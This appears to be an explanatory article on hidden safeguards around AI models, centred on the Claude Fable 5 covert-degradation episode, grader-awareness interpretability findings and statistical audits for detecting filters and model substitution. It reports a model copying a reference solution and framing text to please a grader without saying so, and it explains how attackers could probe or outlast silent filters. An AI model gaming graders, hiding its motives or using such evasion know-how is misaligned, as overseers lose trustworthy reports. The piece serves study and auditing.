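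Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions could be wrong. In one transcript, the model noted in its written reasoning that the task was graded and gave an engineering reason for copying from a reference solution. The autoencoder described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice. It may have detected a hidden motive or inferred one from what the model had already written.

To check the results, Anthropic compared the activations with vectors for statements such as "The Assistant is writing code in a training episode". Activations from transcripts that the autoencoder had marked as grader-aware aligned more closely with these vectors. An attempt to measure the same thing with sparse autoencoders failed. The agreement between the first two methods makes it less likely that the autoencoder's results were entirely made up, but both methods could be responding to signs of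 a training environment in the prompt.

Steering provides evidence that the representation of grader awareness affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic subtracted grader-awareness vectors at all layers, weakly enough that output quality barely changed. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all with the vector that most specifically described exploiting a grader. The content of its solutions changed little, although Anthropic didn't measure this.

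So the model probably used the representation to shape the text without mentioning the grader. This differs from an overridden answer because the model may never have been about to mention it. A penalty on mentioning graders isn't needed to explain the omission, since the coding models in the earlier experiment didn't mention their hacks even without one.

Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model. When the company edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also contribute to these habits.

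## What users and outside researchers can observe

Anthropic could study grader awareness because it had the model's activations. Users and most outside researchers have only the returned text and whatever the operator reports about it. They would find it hard to show that a filter overrode a useful answer, because a poor or missing answer can also have other causes.

### Rival explanations of a poor answer

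Suppose a researcher asks a model to speed up a program that trains neural networks, and the model's code has a bug. The model may lack the skill, but several other causes could produce the same bug. Other causes would instead leave the researcher with no code.

| Cause | What the user may see | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | A wrong or vague answer | Repeated and reworded requests also fail |
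| Learned refusal | Text that declines | Many samples decline, while similar harmless requests succeed |
| Text classifier | An error, an empty reply or an answer that breaks off | A stop reason, if the operator reports one |
| Hidden prompt change | An ordinary answer, perhaps a weaker one | More input tokens than the visible text explains |
| Activation edit | An ordinary answer, perhaps a weaker one | A comparison with the unedited model |
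| Another model answering | An ordinary answer, perhaps in another style | The reported model name, or a test of the model's identity |
| Sampling chance | A failure | Other attempts at the same request succeed |

Causes can also combine, as when a classifier passes a request to a second model that then refuses it.

A single bad answer is very weak evidence of a filter. Suppose a model solves problems like this one 80% of the time, a hidden filter lowers that to 70%, and the filter acts on 0.03% of requests. By Bayes' rule, one failure raises the probability that the filter acted from 0.03% to

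0.0003 × 0.3 / (0.0003 × 0.3 + 0.9997 × 0.2) ≈ 0.045%

If the researcher had reason to think the filter acted on half of such requests, the same failure would raise the probability from 50% to 60%. Either way, the failure multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so the conclusion depends mostly on what the researcher believed beforehand.

Missing answers also complicate automated tests. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that work with text and images, separates system-level refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it won't help. It detects model-level refusals by searching the first 20 characters for phrases such as "I cannot". The form of a reply is a reasonable guide to its cause, but an operator could program a classifier to return an apology that looks like the model's own.

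*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores out of 100 how well a model withstands harmful requests. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing on 67.8% of turns, and its score depended heavily on how those empty replies were treated. It scored 89.9 when they counted as refusals, 72.8 when only scenarios with at least one visible reply were included, and 27.1 when entirely empty scenarios scored zero. Filters probably caused many of the empty replies, but an observer can't confirm that from an empty reply.

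An empty reply can make a model look safer on a safety test but less capable on a test of ability. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software, warns that a refusal on an ability test typically scores zero and then looks the same as a genuine failure.

### The hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post listed three areas in which classifiers would pass requests to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train another). The company promised to tell users whenever a request was passed on.

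A fourth area appeared only in the 319-page system card. For requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing machine-learning chips, Anthropic would make Fable less effective by changing its prompt, activations or weights at run time, as described earlier. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and no other model would take over. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

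According to the card, the restriction was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company expected the developers it was most worried about to ignore them.

The passage spread after two blog posts quoted it, Ready's *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you're a competitor* and Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Willison repeats an argument by Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI that a lab worried about the pace of AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic was doing the reverse, which Howard thought would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of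 power.

Others objected mainly to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from open-model researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, though they seemed oversensitive, but calls the hidden one the damaging part. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) grants that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from using the model, but treats the silence as a serious mistake.

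*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) makes the most detailed case against the scheme. Users had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers by complaining about wrongly blocked requests, but they can't complain about an intervention they can't see. The scope of the safeguards could also grow without outsiders noticing. Much safety research comes close to the restricted area because it involves training and modifying language models. The post reports that almost none of the author's colleagues could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguards, and that many of them were reluctant to use Fable at all. If that was typical, the policy affected well more than the 0.03% of traffic it was meant to change.

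Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In a post on 11 June, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to develop because they must withstand people probing them. Anthropic said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with few false positives. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The company warned that the new version would be easier to work around and that keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a while.

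That problem may have been temporary. By September 2026, Anthropic's developer guide listed frontier language-model development among the categories with few false positives. The figure behind that claim isn't public, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the claim because it charges for refusals in those categories, even when they arrive before any output.

Section 7.6 of the revised system card still describes how the hidden safeguards affected the model. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed instances of Mythos 5, the version of the same weights for vetted partners. It then tracked signs of distress in the text and with internal probes, and found no more with the launched safeguards than without them. Mythos 5 also raised various objections in interviews about the safeguards. Anthropic writes that it had resolved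 the central ones by launch, and that the model prefers the visible replacement but still expresses some concerns.

The prototypes are evidence that a run-time change can disrupt a model's reasoning enough to leave traces in its output. But Anthropic knew when the safeguards were active and could compare the model's output with and without them. A user who saw the same muddled reasoning could not have distinguished it from an ordinary failure, and the launched version was presumably less disruptive.

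### How many requests a test needs

If a filter acts on 0.03% of requests independently, the chance that n random requests include at least one affected case is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

The chance of getting at least one altered answer reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. A researcher could send that many fairly cheaply but would still not know which answers the filter had changed, because perhaps three altered answers would be mixed in with many ordinary failures.

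The affected requests were also unevenly spread. If the 0.1% of organisations produced 0.1% of the traffic and all the affected requests, the safeguards would act on 30% of their requests and none from other organisations. Outside researchers testing their own accounts might never see a case. They would have to recruit about 3,000 organisations at random for a 95% chance of including one of those affected.

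To show that a filter lowers the quality of answers, a researcher has to compare success rates with and without it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real difference 80% of the time, the number of trials needed in each arm is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates.

| Situation | Success without and with the filter | Trials in each arm |
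|---|---|---|
| 30-point fall on every request | 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 10-point fall on every request | 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 10-point fall on 30% of requests | 80% and 77% | 2,900 |
| 10-point fall on 0.03% of requests | 80% and 79.997% | 2.8 billion |

Random sampling is therefore impractical for detecting a rare filter. Researchers have to choose requests that are likely to trigger it, which requires knowing or guessing what it targets.

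Isolating the filter's effect also requires unfiltered output for comparison, and Anthropic made Mythos 5 available only to vetted partners. Outsiders could use an older Claude model, or ask Fable about a neighbouring topic that the safeguards should leave alone. But the older model may be less capable for other reasons, and the neighbouring topic may be easier, so neither comparison would show how much of the difference is due to the filter.

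Even with a good reference model for comparison, outside researchers may not be able to tell from scores whether a filter intervened. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. If each score comes from 445 trials, and we treat the trials as independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Yet according to the logs, 20.9% of Fable's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. The scores alone wouldn't have established that any trials had switched models, because Opus 4.8 is almost as good at these tasks, scoring 82.7%.

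A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported that Fable visibly switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The reader said the work was good enough that they would have missed the switch without the notice.

### What silence hides from an attacker

These numbers also apply to people trying to get round a safeguard, and this is the best argument for keeping the safeguard silent. Many automated jailbreak methods send variations of a prompt and use each response to choose the next. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, an AI Security Institute method that evolves prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. If blocks are visible, the attacker learns this from one request. If the only sign of the safeguard were a fall in success from 80% to 70%, the attacker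 would need hundreds of trials for each variation.

But a filter whose effect is this hard to detect also withholds little. An attacker who can check the results could try again, and if each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, two independent attempts will produce at least one success 91% of the time. To withhold more, the filter has to degrade answers more, and then testers need fewer trials to detect it. Not telling users about the filter gives the most protection on tasks where it is hard to judge whether an answer is good, such as designing a large training run. Honest users are also least likely to notice the filter on those tasks.

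Another objection in the post is that if silence makes safeguards harder to defeat, it is odd that Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks, where the danger seems more immediate. Anthropic's explanation, about releasing the model quickly with narrow targeting, doesn't address this.

### Testing which model answered

Outside researchers have better tools for testing whether a different model produced the answer, which is one of the rival explanations. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe an audit that needs only the returned text. Researchers prompt the model for random digits or short random strings, because different models have different biases when generating them. A classifier trained on labelled responses scores how unusual each string would be for the advertised model.

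If a substitute answers a fraction ε of requests, the responses follow the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where P is the distribution of the advertised model's responses and R is the substitute's. Suppose that 5% of the real model's strings look unusual and 45% of the substitute's do. If 17% of the strings from the suspect service look unusual, the estimate is

ε = (0.17 − 0.05) / (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.3

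For pairs of commercial models that the method could separate well enough, it detected a 30% substitution rate with an average power of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 1.7%. The number of queries needed is roughly inversely proportional to the substitution rate ε, so detecting rare substitution takes many queries.

The audit can detect a difference between two services even when neither has replaced the model. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers offering the same model, the audit flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to real differences in how the providers run the model, such as rounding its weights to fewer digits.

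Hidden prompts also complicate identity tests. *AgentProv* (2026) tests a model's identity by recording which tools it calls, on the theory that a short hidden prompt changes these choices less than it changes wording. A control experiment kept a model's weights the same and varied only the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the user's text, so any verdict of "different model" had to be wrong. The paper concludes that its method tolerates small prompt changes but is sensitive to large injected prompts, which could therefore make the same model look like a different one.

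It also used token counts to look for hidden prompts at nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, and found them at some of the nine. If a provider reports more input tokens than the user's text and the model's standard formatting would produce, the provider has probably added text. A steering vector adds no tokens, so this check would miss it.

None of these tests would have been much use against Fable's original safeguards. A request for random digits has nothing to do with language-model development, so it wouldn't have triggered them, and the service would have passed the audit.

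### What the API now discloses

Under the original scheme, the API could have returned an altered answer with an ordinary stop reason and the name of the model the developer had requested. It now returns several pieces of information when a classifier declines a request.

| Item in the response | What it reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reason | That a classifier declined the request | Whether an ordinary-looking answer contains a learned refusal |
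| Category | The policy area, such as cyber or frontier language models | Which passage triggered the classifier; the category can also be blank |
| Model name | Which model produced the returned answer | Whether the operator changed its prompt or activations |
| Fallback marker | Where one model took over from another, and the category | Nothing appears on later turns sent straight to the second model |
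| Record of attempts | Each model that ran, with token counts | What a declined attempt had computed |

The record of attempts is the most useful item for testing the override hypothesis. If a declined attempt has zero output tokens, the first model hadn't written anything for the filter to discard, whereas a count of sixty means it had written some text, even if the developer never receives it. No one can tell from the count whether that text was useful or, in either case, what the activations contained.

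A developer who looks only for the fallback marker will miss some switches. When Anthropic sends later turns straight to the second model, they carry no marker, because no classifier declined them. The model name and the record of attempts still identify them. In a streamed answer, the original model's name appears at the start, so if the answer is interrupted and another model finishes it, the developer has to check the later marker or the final record to find out.

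UK AISI's documentation says that the category of the declined attempt is unavailable after a fallback, whereas Anthropic's guide says the marker includes it. An update to the interface may explain the difference. UK AISI logs which model served each response, so evaluators can separate Fable's results from Opus's instead of averaging them.

When a filter switches models, people using Anthropic's apps see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, but they have to guess why the filter acted. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. A document the user never looked at closely can therefore trigger a switch, and the notice may seem unrelated to the question.

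All of these items come from the operator. They make a visible filter easy to identify, but they can't rule out an invisible one.

### Promises, logs and outside checks

Published rules for a model's behaviour don't necessarily cover what an operator does to the model afterwards. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that under Claude's constitution, the model should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The Fable safeguards could make the deployed system do the opposite without any change to that document. Forethought notes that operators can introduce and withdraw such interventions quickly and could limit them to a political group or a single person, which makes them easier to hide than a change in training.

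Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions. It also proposes that they replace model specifications with system specifications, which would cover the model and the prompts, filters and edits around it. This would remove the ambiguity in the Fable case. An employee who discovered a hidden steering vector could point to a specific broken promise, and Forethought argues that whistleblowing would then be reasonable.

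A pledge alone is weak protection, as Forethought acknowledges, because outsiders would struggle to detect a violation. It also needs a standard for how prominently companies disclose the interventions they do use. Anthropic had disclosed the Fable policy in a section of the card that few users would read. Users could learn from the card that some answers would be worse, but not which ones. This disclosure led to the reversal.

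Logs could supply that missing information if the operator recorded, for each request, the full prompt the network processed, the weights in use, any activation edit with its layer and strength, and every classifier decision. In a random sample of a million logged requests, a filter that affects 0.03% of requests should appear about 300 times, give or take 34, so an auditor could check Anthropic's estimate without judging the quality of any answer. The auditor could then rerun the affected requests with the filter switched off and measure how much the filter had worsened the answers users received. Determining how the filter changed the computation would be harder, because more than one explanation can fit the evidence even with full access.

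An auditor could do this in confidence, preserving some of the security benefit of silence, but the audit wouldn't help users who were relying on a weakened answer at the time. Anthropic already runs verification programmes for organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a similar programme could notify verified researchers when a safeguard had acted on their requests. Attackers would then have to pass verification before they could use the notices as feedback.

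An operator could still leave an intervention out of the log. An auditor could compare the logged outputs with fresh runs of the declared system, but sampling makes outputs vary, and a rare omission would be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on model substitution relies on trusted hardware when only a small fraction of requests is affected. Such hardware can produce a signed statement of the software it ran. The statement would have to cover everything between the user's request and the returned text, because a statement covering only the weights would still be valid if other software had added a steering vector.
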